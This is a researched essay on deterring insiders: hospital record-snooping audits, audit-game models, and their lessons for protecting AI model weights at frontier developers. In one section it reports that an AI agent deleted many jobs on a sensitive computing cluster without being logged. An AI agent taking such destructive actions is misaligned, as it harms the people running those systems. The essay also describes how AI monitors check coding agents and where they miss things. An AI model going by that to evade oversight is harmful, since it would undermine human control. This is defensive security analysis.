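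Among people who had failed at least once, 26.5 percent of the warned group clicked on two of the emails, compared with 37 percent of the control group. For all three emails, the figures were 6.6 and 15 percent. These reductions, of about 28 and 56 percent, are much smaller than the hospital's 95 percent, probably because being careful doesn't always protect people from a convincing fake.

In the same experiment, staff who got only the warnings did at least as well as staff who got only training pages, and few people read the training material. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the content of the training. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email did not help. The experiment lasted only a few weeks, so it doesn't show whether the effect would have worn off.

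Feedback without consequences can even do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier study of the same kind of training, 801 people in the group shown a training page after clicking fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in an equally large group shown no page. The 2024 interviews suggest this may be because some employees thought the page meant that the company's IT department had stopped a real attack, and some concluded that mistakes had no repercussions. A snooper who gets a vague, automatic notice and no follow-up might also conclude that there are no repercussions.

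Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the test on 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and found that training had no significant effect on how often they clicked on or reported an email. Several large studies have now tested phishing training, including some by people with no product to sell, but only one small trial has tested warnings about snooping.

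### Messages from the top

Hospital leaders and regulators mostly rely on general deterrence, through messages to all staff. NHS England's *Accessing Patient Data* (2026) campaign, which began on July 8, has the slogan "Don't let curiosity kill your career." According to SC Media, the accompanying guidance warns that offenders could lose their professional accreditation as well as their jobs.

Those threats are severe, but the emails in the hospital trial worked without anyone being punished during it. The emailed staff learned that the hospital had seen what they did. A nurse who reads the campaign's posters, but knows a colleague who looked up an ex-husband's record and heard nothing, will reasonably judge the risk by what happened to the colleague. The ICO also prosecutes too few people for the threat of a criminal record to be very credible. A hospital could make its posters more believable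 by printing how many people it caught last month.

Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, recommends that when an incident is likely to attract publicity, the most senior leaders quickly remind all staff of their duty of confidentiality. He calls such messages "a genuinely effective deterrent." His advice is sensible because the message arrives when staff are tempted, concerns patients they have just heard about on the news, and costs nothing. The phishing experiments also give some support for using short reminders rather than courses.

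But neither the hospital trial nor the phishing experiments tested a message sent to everyone before anyone has done wrong, and Arnold doesn't explain how he knows that such messages work. The few relevant cases are discouraging. Three UCLA employees snooped on a well-known patient a month after the Spears firings made national news, and Nottingham ran a poster campaign the year before its staff opened the attack victims' records.

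Staff also snoop for different reasons, as the National Data Guardian stresses. A leader's message might stop a curious porter or a worried colleague who didn't know the rule, but it would do little about someone who knows the rule and means harm.

The NHS could test Arnold's claim. Whenever a hospital treated the victims of a notorious crime or accident, it would check every access to their records within a week or so, as the Liverpool trust did after Southport. At some of these hospitals, chosen at random, the chief executive would also send a message on the first day. Without random selection, the comparison would mislead, because leaders who send such messages promptly probably also run hospitals that check their logs. Such incidents are rare, so the trial might take years. A quicker trial would send half of a hospital's ordinary wards a monthly note on how many people the hospital had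 caught. Researchers would then count first offenses, which the 2018 trial did not do.

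## The theory of auditing when only some alerts can be checked

A nurse may open a neighbor's record if she thinks the hospital won't notice. The hospital can change her chances of being caught, but its privacy office has time to check only a fraction of the alerts its software raises, so it has to decide which to check and how often. Computer scientists have studied this decision with audit games, mathematical models in which a hospital chooses a checking policy and a would-be snooper responds to it.

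The theory builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that people commit crimes when they expect to gain more than they lose. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies this to organizations such as hospitals. In its model, the hospital first commits to a probability of auditing each kind of access and to a level of punishment. The employee knows both and chooses the access they expect to benefit from most, or none. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

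A hospital has reasons to tell its staff how it audits them. Staff can learn a good deal about the policy anyway by watching who gets caught, and a policy that works only while it stays secret fails once someone works it out. Publishing the policy also makes it easier to predict how staff will respond.

### The break-even audit rate

Suppose an employee gains *b* from opening a record if nobody audits the access, and suffers a penalty *c* if somebody does. The probability of an audit is *p*. On average, snooping is then worth

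(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*

Snooping doesn't pay when this is zero or less, so the hospital needs

*p* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *c*)

Only the ratio of *b* to *c* affects the required audit rate, so the units don't matter. If a look at a neighbor's record is worth 1 and dismissal is a penalty of 50, the hospital has to audit 1 access in 51, or about 2 percent. At that rate a snooper gets away with 50 looks on average before an audit, and together those looks are worth as much as the penalty takes away. If the penalty is only 20, perhaps a suspension, the rate rises to about 5 percent. If someone has offered the employee money and the look is worth 1,000, the hospital has to audit about 95 percent of accesses for a penalty of 50 to deter it.

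This version assumes that an employee loses the gain when caught. That suits a thief who has to return the money, but a snooper can't unread a record. If the offender keeps the gain either way, snooping is worth *b* − *pc*, and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *b* / *c*

Since *p* can't exceed 1, no audit rate is enough once *b* is larger than *c*.

| Gain *b* | Penalty *c* | Audit rate needed if the offender loses the gain | Audit rate needed if the offender keeps the gain |
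|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 33% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 95% | No rate is enough |

The two versions hardly differ for idle curiosity, but the second is much more demanding for larger gains. *Audit Mechanisms for Provable Risk Management and Accountable Data Governance* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2012) uses the second, and counts curiosity and revenge as gains along with money. In its example, the harshest punishment, dismissal, equals a $10 loss to the employee per violation. An employee who gains $6 is deterred if the chance of getting caught is at least 60 percent, and nothing deters one who gains $11. The paper also cites reports that an ordinary patient's record sells for about $50.

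The dollar values are illustrative, but real hospitals can do no worse than fire an employee, and prosecutors, who can do more, rarely get involved. If someone offers an employee a lot of money for a record, the hospital probably has to rely on blocking the employee's access to it.

### How often the hospital really catches people

The audit rate in the formula is the chance that the hospital catches one particular improper access. It is lower than the share of alerts the hospital checks, because some snooping never sets off an alert. If the software flags one in five improper accesses by careful snoopers, the hospital must check 10 percent of its alerts to have a 2 percent chance of catching each one. If the software flags fewer than one in fifty, even checking every alert won't reach 2 percent. A more precise detector also helps deterrence, because with fewer false alarms the same reviewers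 can check a larger share of the alerts.

By this standard, Haga Hospital's planned six random checks a year were close to useless. The chance of being sampled was so low that the checks would deter a calculating snooper only if the harm to them of being caught were almost 5,000 times the benefit of looking.

Complaints from patients and reports from colleagues also raise *p*, and the 2012 model includes these discoveries outside the audit. If audits catch 40 percent of improper accesses and complaints expose a tenth of the rest, the total chance of discovery is 46 percent. Snooping on a patient who would never suspect anything is therefore less risky than snooping on one who might complain, but an audit would still have a 40 percent chance of catching it.

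### Why hospitals don't simply punish harder

Raising the penalty reduces the need for reviewers. With *b* at 1, doubling *c* from 50 to 100 halves the audit rate that the hospital needs. But in both models, Blocki and colleagues treat harsher penalties as a loss to the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive and, in the 2012 version, attracts fewer recruits.

The 2012 paper uses its model to explain why hospitals punish doctors and nurses differently for the same violation. A hospital that would lose more by firing a surgeon than a clerk has a reason to go easy on the surgeon, as UCLA seems to have done over the Spears records. Under the formula, the hospital then has to audit the employees it punishes more lightly more often. If doctors expect a suspension worth 20 and clerks expect a dismissal worth 50, it has to audit doctors two and a half times as often to deter both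 groups equally.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the 2013 model so that the hospital can set a separate punishment for each kind of violation. It also allows for auditors who can each check only some kinds of violation, which fits Nottingham's experience that judging a specialist's access takes clinical knowledge.

A hospital's interests also differ from its patients'. In the 2012 model, the hospital loses nothing when snooping goes undiscovered. Blocki and colleagues found that dividing the audit budget to suit the hospital might leave patients unprotected, so they proposed a second method that also keeps inspections and punishments above a minimum. They also proposed that the hospital publish its policy and later use a record of its audits to prove that it followed the policy. HIPAA requires neither a minimum inspection rate nor a published policy. The proof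 matters because a hospital may not follow its own policy, as happened at Haga, which had a written sampling policy and didn't carry it out.

### Why reviewers shouldn't follow a fixed order

Most hospitals have several kinds of alert, and the obvious approach is to check the most serious kind first and work down the list until the day ends. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, explain why that goes wrong, using the logs of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On a typical workday its staff made about 1.8 million accesses, which set off more than 30,000 alerts of various kinds. The researchers concentrated on alerts about people the employee might know:

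| What employee and patient share | Average alerts a day | Snooper's gain in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Last name | 183 | 10 |
| Department | 32 | 12 |
| Neighborhood (homes within half a mile) | 114 | 12 |
| Last name and address | 15 | 24 |
| Last name and neighborhood | 24 | 25 |
| Address and neighborhood | 20 | 25 |
| Last name, address and neighborhood | 32 | 27 |

Suppose the privacy office can check 90 alerts a day and starts with the largest gains. The bottom four rows add up to about 91 alerts, so on an average day the reviewers don't reach the other three kinds of alert. An employee who knows this will leave her family's records alone and read about a co-worker or a neighbor instead, with no risk.

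A hospital therefore can't judge an audit policy only by the kinds of snooping it checks, because checking one kind more often may lead snoopers to switch to another. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models many different people responding to one audit policy. It compares audit probabilities to road tolls, which redistribute traffic by changing the cost of each route.

Yan and colleagues' solution has two parts. The hospital caps the number of checks for each kind of alert, and it draws the order at random each day from a short list, with probabilities calculated in advance. In a small invented example, four kinds of alert produce about 19 alerts a day, reviewers can check ten, and the cap is three of each kind. A successful look is worth least for kind 1 and most for kind 4. The best policy uses four orders:

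| Order of checking | Share of days |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 41% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 39% |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 8% |

On an average day, reviewers check three alerts of each of the first three kinds in the order and one of the last kind. Over many days, they check 50 to 55 percent of every kind, with slightly higher shares for the kinds that tempt people more, so even a snooper who knows all of this can't find a kind of record that is safe to open.

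Finding the exact best policy becomes impractical as the number of alert types grows, so Yan and colleagues used an approximate search. In the small example, it came within about 1 percent of the best possible result when the search was fine enough.

Yan and colleagues then tested the method on 28 workdays of the Vanderbilt log, which contained 48.6 million accesses, and it beat every alternative they tried. Checking alerts in a fixed order of seriousness did very poorly. Choosing the order at random, without calculating the probabilities, was also much worse at most budgets. They compare that approach to waiting for whichever patient calls the privacy office. With 90 or more checks a day, the calculated policy deterred every potential snooper in the model.

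The comparison between policies is more convincing than the figure of 90. Yan and colleagues drew 50 employees and 50 patients from those involved in alerts, and assumed that all the employees were ready to snoop. They call their payoffs ad hoc, and set the penalty at 15, which is less than the gain from looking up a relative. Applying the break-even condition to each row of the table, including their small deduction for making an attempt, gives about 180 checks on an average day. The figure of 90 is probably lower partly because of quiet days, when the same number of checks covers a larger share of alerts, and partly because of which pairs were sampled. A different sample or harsher penalties could change it a lot.

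### Warning some users before the record opens

Random checking still needs enough reviewers to reach the break-even rate. In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), Yan, Xu and colleagues found a way to deter more snooping with the same number of checks. When an access sets off an alert, the system sometimes shows a message before opening the record, such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" The user can proceed or quit, and at the end of the day the privacy office audits some of the alerts.

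The method concentrates audits on people who saw the warning. Under the paper's payoffs, a snooper who looks up someone with the same last name gains 400 if unaudited and loses 2,000 if audited, so the break-even audit rate is 400/2,400, or one in six. Suppose the hospital can audit ten of every 100 such accesses. At that 10 percent rate, a snooper gains on average. If the hospital warns 60 of every 100 users and audits only warned users, a warned user's chance of being audited is ten in 60, which is the break-even rate.

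| | No warnings | 60 of every 100 users warned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit after a warning | | 1 in 6 |
| Chance of an audit without a warning | 1 in 10 | None |
| Snoopers who open the record | 100 | 40 |
| Snoopers the hospital catches | 10 | 0 |

The hospital prevents 60 improper accesses without hiring anyone. It also catches nobody, so a manager who judged the privacy office by how many snoopers it caught would think the office had stopped working.

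An employee might try to beat the system by quitting whenever a warning appears and trying again until none does. Yan and colleagues would reserve 1 or 5 percent of the audit budget for people who return after quitting, which should be enough if few people do this. They also adjusted the method to use the budget more slowly in the evening, because otherwise a snooper could wait until the day's audits had run out.

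The tests used 56 working days of Vanderbilt's log from 2017, with about 10.75 million different pairings of employee, patient and day. The seven kinds of alert came to about 460 a day. The researchers compared the hospital's expected loss, over 15 test days, with and without warnings:

| Checks a day | Loss reduced by, if scaring off an innocent user costs 1 | Loss reduced by, if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
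| 30 | 16% | 7% |
| 50 | 47% | 36% |
| 70 | 77% | 69% |

The researchers calculated these reductions in loss from payoffs they had set based on one expert's advice. They did not measure how many actual snoopers stopped after seeing a warning.

The cost of frightening off innocent staff is the most doubtful number. In the Vanderbilt data, users who saw the hospital's existing warnings backed out 18.6 percent of the time, and the model treats that as the rate for users with a legitimate reason. The highest cost in the table is 10, compared with the 400 the hospital loses when it misses someone reading a namesake's record. If one of those who backed out was a nurse who needed to see an allergy, 10 is far too low. Yan and colleagues say they know of no perfect measure for this cost, and they prove that when it is high enough, the best policy is to send no warnings. A hospital could learn more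 by asking a sample of people who backed out why they did.

### Do snoopers calculate?

All of these models assume that a snooper knows the odds and weighs them correctly. The 2012 paper relaxes this assumption slightly by letting employees act unpredictably a small fraction of the time (3 percent in its example).

Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, tested a similar warning system on 100 people recruited online. Each played an employee stealing data from one of six computers, two of which were monitored. The screen showed the reward, the penalty and the chance of monitoring for each computer. After choosing a target, players often saw a message that it was being monitored, along with the probability that the message was false. The designers set that probability so that attacking despite the message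 had an average payoff of zero. Players went through with about 79 percent of attacks, compared with about 33 percent for a perfectly rational player.

The players risked only points worth two cents each, and nobody could lose a job, so the experiment probably exaggerates how boldly hospital staff would behave. But it still suggests that a hospital shouldn't set its audit rate exactly at break-even, where continuing has the same expected payoff as quitting and the method depends on people choosing to quit. In the last-name example, the hospital could audit one in four warned users instead of one in six. With the same ten audits, it could then warn only 40 users out of 100, so in theory it would prevent fewer accesses, but it would have a larger margin for people who misjudge the odds.

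Hospital staff usually don't know the odds either. Gaia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Good News and Bad News About Incentives to Violate the Health Insurance*, asked 523 American undergraduates what payment they would accept to leak patient information, and how likely they thought they were to get caught. In a scenario about a nurse's aide, 74 percent of those who put their chance of getting caught at 25 percent or lower named a price, compared with 14 percent of those who put it at 93 percent or higher.

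This fits Becker's theory, but the questions were hypothetical, and students who found the idea repugnant may also have assumed they would get caught. In another scenario, the money would pay for treatment to save the student's mother, and 78 percent said they would take it. Even most of those who thought they would almost certainly be caught said yes, because for them the gain was larger than any penalty.

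Half of the students first read short accounts of real people who had been fined or jailed for breaking HIPAA. Reading these made no significant difference to how likely they thought they were to get caught. Gaia and colleagues also cite a study by Herath and Rao, which found that people's intention to follow security policies rose with the certainty of detection but not with the severity of the penalty. In the formula, doubling the penalty has about the same effect as doubling the audit rate. But if Herath and Rao are right, a hospital should focus on catching people rather than on harsher penalties.

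The theory explains snooping for money more easily than snooping out of curiosity. Healthcare Innovation's *What George Clooney Can Teach Us About Medical Privacy* (2011) describes how a New Jersey hospital reportedly suspended dozens of employees over access to the actor's records after his motorcycle accident, and concludes that curiosity often overrides policy. In *Jussie Smollett Incident Shows Need for HIPAA Training Audits*, Rosati, a health-care specialist, says that training tells staff how audit trails will catch them, "but they do it anyway," which she attributes to bad judgment.

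Staff may not be so bad at judging the odds of being punished for snooping in an ordinary patient's record, since those who have seen colleagues do it without consequence may know the odds better than the trainer does. The warning emails tested in 2018 also fit this explanation, since almost all the staff who learned that the hospital had seen their snooping stopped.

Snooping on famous patients is better evidence of impulse. A hospital is quite likely to check who opened a celebrity's record, and staff have read about the firings. If a snooper has an 80 percent chance of getting caught and would lose 50 units of value by being fired, a look has to be worth at least 40 units to justify the risk. Few people can want to read an actor's x-ray report that much, so those who look may not think about the odds until afterwards.

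If three in ten snoopers act on impulse like this, even a perfect audit policy can deter at most seven in ten improper accesses. An on-screen warning might stop some of the impulsive snoopers, whatever the audit rate, because it interrupts them just as they are tempted. So warnings could be worth using even if the 2019 paper's calculations are wrong about why people quit.

A hospital that doesn't trust its guesses about gains and penalties could adjust its audits by trial and error. *Regret Minimizing Audits* describes a mechanism that learns over successive rounds how many accesses to inspect and which ones, and it can treat celebrity records as a separate type. The hospital doesn't have to estimate how much a curious employee values seeing a record, but the mechanism can learn only from snooping that is discovered.

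## What carries over to insiders with access to AI model weights

An engineer who wants to steal model weights from a frontier developer starts out much like a hospital clerk who wants to read a neighbor's chart. Both have valid accounts, and both know that a log records what they do. How far the resemblance goes depends on who can reach the weights and what the company checks when they do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a good deal about this since 2024. Outside auditors have examined parts of its security program, but its descriptions are self-reported, like the answers American hospitals gave federal inspectors in 2012.

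### Who can reach the weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* argued that developers needed far better security than they were on course to have. It called the weights a company's crown jewels because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. A summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 ways of attacking the weights and five levels of security, SL1 to SL5. RAND advised companies to set up insider-threat programs and reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights. Developers can reduce access in this way, but hospitals can hardly do the same with patient records.

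That October, Anthropic announced non-binding plans along these lines, which it lists on its safety policy web page (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to end permanent high-privilege access to the weights, build research tools that work without direct access, and check accesses by hand as well as automatically.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls on employee access to model weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under ASL-3, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The process resembles a hospital's break-the-glass prompt, but it applies to every request and requires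 a colleague's approval.

In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights. Most of them mainly stop outsiders who have stolen an employee's password or laptop. Approved devices, hourly logins and network restrictions do little to stop an employee who is using their own approved laptop, in the office, with permission. Four of the ten would still hinder that person: the requirement for a second approval, the limit on how fast data can leave, the block on saving weights to outside storage, and the central monitoring of logs.

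Anthropic already collects security logs centrally and runs automated checks on them, but it doesn't yet have complete records of how it builds its models. In a roadmap updated in October, the company aims to have centralized records of all critical development work by January 1, 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Which insiders the standard excludes

ASL-3 covers criminal hackers, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who, unlike a basic insider, has permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

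These labels describe a person's access, not their skill. A careless researcher who can request the weights counts as sophisticated, while a brilliant programmer on another team counts as basic. The standard therefore leaves out authorized users, the equivalent of everyone with a login at a hospital. A hospital privacy policy written this way would not cover snooping by staff who can open patients' records.

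Until May 14, 2025, the exclusion was narrower, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic widened the footnote that day, calling the revision minor, and activated ASL-3 the same month. The change was minor for protection against criminal hackers, but it removed most of the promised protection against insiders.

Anthropic's controls still apply to these people, who need a colleague's approval like anyone else, but the company doesn't claim the controls would stop them. In February 2026, it said that defending against such insiders would take more investment than it had made so far. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic still excluded them from its security claims in August and believes no frontier developer meets the higher bar. In the public version of its own report, Anthropic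 also blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying the six.

The wording may also cover people who are not employees. Cloud companies own many of the machines that process the weights, and some of their staff can presumably access those machines. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders and approval for access.

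Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, proposes that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could not cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone, up to and including the chief executive. The policy also recommends protection against theft at roughly RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, since competitors might not follow them.

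### Insider cases at AI companies

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents were about AI chip technology and that he wanted them for a startup in China; he took no model weights.

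According to the 2024 indictment, Google caught Ding in a smaller incident in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded some files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google searched his past network activity and found the earlier copying only after it learned, later that month, that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as a startup's chief executive. The evidence had been there for up to 19 months. UCLA made the same mistake when it caught Lawanda Jackson once and didn't check what else she was opening.

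Another developer, xAI, had more success with its logs. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models as he was leaving for a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, it discovered the copying a little over two weeks later, in a routine review of logs from its security software, and the engineer had tried to hide what he did by deleting system logs and browser history. These are one side's allegations, and the suit was about trade secrets generally.

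An access log could not have revealed the recording device that OpenAI discovered on September 30, 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI traced it to an engineer, fired him and called the FBI, which arrested him the following week. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had joined the company in 2025. He is charged with intercepting conversations and has not yet been tried. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

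In April 2026, contractors working for outside data-labeling companies got hold of a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including an unreleased one, for about two weeks. They could not copy the weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it but, like the Nottingham trust, took much longer to notice the problem than to deal with it.

None of the four cases involved model weights. That could mean the extra controls on weights work, that few insiders have tried, or that some have succeeded unnoticed. These cases can't settle the question because they include only incidents that companies found and that became public.

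### Hospitals and developers compared

| | Hospital | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | Thousands (about 19,000 staff at Nottingham) | Far fewer for weights, if the company follows RAND's advice |
| Accesses | Often more than a million a day | Few by people, many by automated systems |
| Link to an approved task | Logs rarely record a reason | Anthropic requires a written reason and a second approval |
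| Cost of delay | Possibly a patient's life | Staff time, and sometimes a longer outage |
| Harm from one access | Usually to one patient, sometimes severe | Potentially to very many people, if someone copies the weights |
| Motive | Mostly curiosity or worry, sometimes money | Money, a new job, or a foreign government |
| Power to alter the log | Nurses and clerks have none | Some of the people under watch may run the logging |
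| Who complains | Patients and their families | Usually nobody |

A developer can restrict and check access much more strictly than a hospital can, but it has far more to lose from one failure and will get less outside help in noticing it.

### Hospital findings that fail

Hospitals let staff open records first and check later because an unconscious patient can't wait. That reason doesn't apply to model weights, since nobody is likely to die because an engineer waits twenty minutes for a colleague to approve a request. Developers have emergencies too, such as servers breaking at night when customers depend on them, but they can keep a second approver on call. They therefore lack the hospitals' reason for giving hundreds of people standing access and relying on checking the logs for misuse afterward.

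Auditing after the fact also repairs much less of the harm when someone steals model weights. A hospital that fires a snooper can't make them forget what they read, but it does stop them from reading more. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model outside the company's monitoring and safeguards and pass copies to others, and nobody can get those copies back. A quick warning email can prevent repeat snooping, but a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. An audit could still identify the thief, help the police and discourage others.

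The damage from stolen weights may shrink over time as freely available models catch up. The ai.rud.is blogger thinks that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would give a criminal little that they couldn't get for free by waiting. This is one person's opinion of one pair of models, and the same would not be true of a model well ahead of everything available. Still, it suggests that developers should guard their newest weights most closely.

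Waiting for a complaint also fails for model weights. Families, patients and their lawyers prompted most of the hospital searches that found anything, and a patient can notice when a secret gets out. A developer gets no such sign when a stolen model runs on someone else's computers. Ding's appearance at the conference in Beijing prompted the investigation in his case, but a thief who doesn't want investors has no reason to present in public.

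Developers can create partial substitutes. Anthropic's 2024 plans included rewarding staff for reporting risks and planting fake model weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so almost every alert from one deserves an investigation, which isn't true of alerts from hospital software. A hospital could use a fake celebrity's record in the same way. But an authorized researcher already knows where the real weights are, so decoys mostly catch outsiders and the insiders whom Anthropic calls "basic".

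The number of accesses is another hospital problem that mostly disappears with model weights. If 100 employees each asked for the weights twice a day and each request took ten minutes to review, checking them all would take about 33 hours of work a day, which four or five people could do. Haga Hospital would have needed several hundred people to check every admission by hand. Improper requests for weights are probably even rarer than improper accesses at a hospital, but a company that can review every request doesn't need software to choose which ones to check. In 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related jobs. The same share of the Nottingham trust's staff would be almost 1,000 people.

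This calculation covers only people who request access to the weights. Automated systems load the weights all day to answer customers, and an engineer who can change those systems may not need to request access. Anthropic's 2024 plans therefore paired the second approval with mandatory review of code that runs in production. A developer that reviewed every request but not the code would have the same kind of gap as UCLA in 2006, which monitored some of its records systems while a snooper used the others.

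### Hospital findings that hold in part

Norwegian hospital staff used the exception route so often that the reasons they typed became useless. Approvals could become useless too. A colleague who has approved 500 honest requests will probably read the next one quickly, and will usually know and like the person asking. Anthropic has already seen this in a related task. Its February 2026 report says that employees are not very careful when they check the actions of AI coding tools before allowing them, probably because almost none of the checks turn up anything malicious. Most users approve code changes automatically.

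Requests for weights are fewer than a hospital's prompts, so a developer has a better chance of keeping approvers alert. Its security team could also test them by occasionally sending a request with a bad justification and counting how many colleagues approve it. The team would need to vary these requests, since approvers would soon learn to recognize fakes that look alike.

Account sharing, which contributed to the snooping at UCLA and Cedars-Sinai, should also be less of a problem, because an Anthropic employee would have to hand over a physical key. That is harder to do absentmindedly and leaves the owner without one. Two people who agree to steal together can still approve each other's requests. No hospital study measures how often employees would collude this way, because one person can open a chart alone.

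The hospital lesson about speed applies with an important difference. Reading a diagnosis takes seconds, so even a live alert comes too late. Weights are very large files, several terabytes for some models, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Suppose that a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is 100 megabits a second, roughly a home internet connection:

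| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes | Would a nightly check come in time? | Would a weekly check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | About 4 hours | Probably not | No |
| 100 megabits a second | About 44 hours | Yes | Probably not |
| 10 megabits a second | About 18 days | Yes | Yes |

The limit gives someone time to read the log and stop the transfer, which hospitals never get. Anthropic calls its limits preliminary and hopes eventually to make them so low that a thief would struggle to finish before the company noticed. The limits don't help against someone who carries a disk out of a data center. In October 2026 the company added the physical security of data centers to its goals.

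Detection software also carries over in part, though AI now does more of the work. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's models checked a sample of what AI coding tools did for the company's staff and flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed the common false alarms, a third program summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Hospitals likewise use a filter and a detector, after which a person sees only a tiny fraction of the activity.

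In tests, the first model caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks and did slightly better on some other sets. Anthropic didn't evaluate the second model, which filters out false alarms, so nobody could say how much real misconduct it threw away with them. Hospital buyers need to ask the same question about Maize Analytics. Because the attacks were simulated, the scores mainly show that the first model recognizes the kinds of attack that testers think of.

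By August the monitors were reading all of some kinds of internal AI use, 25 or 5 percent of others, and 0.2 percent or less of the rest. They watch AI tools and were not built to catch an employee stealing weights. But Anthropic plans to use AI to search its central records for worrying behavior by insiders, who now include AI agents because agents also hold accounts.

Warnings will probably help with a smaller share of the problem for model weights than for patient records. Most repeat offenders in the hospital trial kept returning to one patient's record, presumably because they cared about that person. Nobody reads model weights out of nosiness, because people can't learn anything by reading a file of numbers. The closest counterpart to the snooping employee is an engineer who copies weights to an unapproved machine because the approved one is slow. A warning the same night would very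 likely stop that engineer from doing it again.

The weights of a leading model could be worth so much to a buyer that the thief's gain exceeds any penalty an employer can impose, and then no audit rate would deter the theft. Courts can impose heavier penalties than employers. Ding faced up to 10 years in prison on each trade-secret count and 15 on each espionage count, whereas Huping Zhou got four months for snooping at UCLA. But long sentences deter only people who think they could be arrested. The OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a court filing reported in Constantin (2026), *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*.

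### Hospital findings that carry over

The most useful finding from hospitals is that access logs don't expose snooping until someone is assigned to read them, which is probably why Nottingham took so much longer than Liverpool to find its snoopers. Anthropic had a similar delay in 2026. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, a security incident during testing of Anthropic's models in April went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its existing transcripts two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents.

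Incomplete monitoring is also a problem in both settings. Nottingham at first searched only five of its 455 computer systems. At Anthropic, an AI agent working for an employee deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it because it hadn't been logging that employee's use of AI. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of such clusters.

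A log can also stop without anyone noticing. In 2012, 39 percent of American hospitals' logs didn't record being switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, and this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The incident involved what contractors could ask a model and never exposed the weights, but it is a good argument for an alarm that goes off when a log stops.

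Tampering with the log is a much bigger danger at AI developers than at hospitals. The people with access to the weights include highly skilled programmers, and a few of them may maintain the logging system. The federal inspectors' worry about hospital administrators therefore applies to a much larger share of the people being monitored. Developers can copy the protections against tampering that American certification rules require of health-record software. Storing a second copy of the log where the engineers who use the weights have no access would also help.

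Hospitals and AI companies both need to pay particular attention to people who are leaving. Zhou read hundreds of records after UCLA gave him notice. The xAI engineer allegedly copied files in his last days at the company, and Ding downloaded his stolen documents to his own computer shortly before resigning. Closing an account promptly is easy, but reviewing a departing employee's log takes more work and has to go back a long way. Ding had finished most of his copying eight months before he left, so a company that reviewed only his last 90 days would have missed nearly all of it.

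Valued staff may also be punished less, as UCLA's doctors seem to have been over the Spears records. A frontier developer has even more reason to be lenient with a star researcher, who could join a competitor within a week. In the audit models, the remedy is to check people more often when the organization is reluctant to punish them. That would mean reading the logs of senior researchers and executives most closely. Someone would also have to be willing to question the chief executive's requests, and an approver whose job depends on the chief executive is less likely to do that.

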